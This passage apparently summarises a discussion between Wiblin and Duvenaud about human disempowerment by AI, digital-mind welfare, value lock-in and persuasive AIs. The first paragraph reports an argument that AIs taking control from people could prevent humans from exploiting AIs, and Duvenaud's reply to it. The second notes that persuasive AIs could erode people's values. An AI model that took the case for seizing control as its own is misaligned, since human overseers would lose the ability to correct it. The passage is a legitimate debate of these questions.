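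Wiblin also says someone might welcome human disempowerment because AIs may turn out to have experiences and preferences of their own, and people might exploit them forever. AIs that took control could prevent that moral disaster. Duvenaud thinks it would be a lucky coincidence if giving up control led to the best result, since competing AIs might create and mistreat lesser AIs. His reply weakens the case for handing over power, but people who kept control might still exploit AIs. They could still owe digital minds decent treatment, and a cap on copying would make such treatment easier to provide.

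Duvenaud would fix values only at an abstract level rather than preserve every present custom. Those values could include a commitment to let particular beliefs change. He also accepts that AIs may eventually make most decisions, provided that people would approve of the results if asked. A society could follow this approach by keeping its values open to argument but limiting how far any group could change them by multiplying faster. Arguments made by AIs would be the hard cases, because someone who changed their mind after talking to a very persuasive AI might not know whether they had learned something or lost a value they would have wanted to keep.
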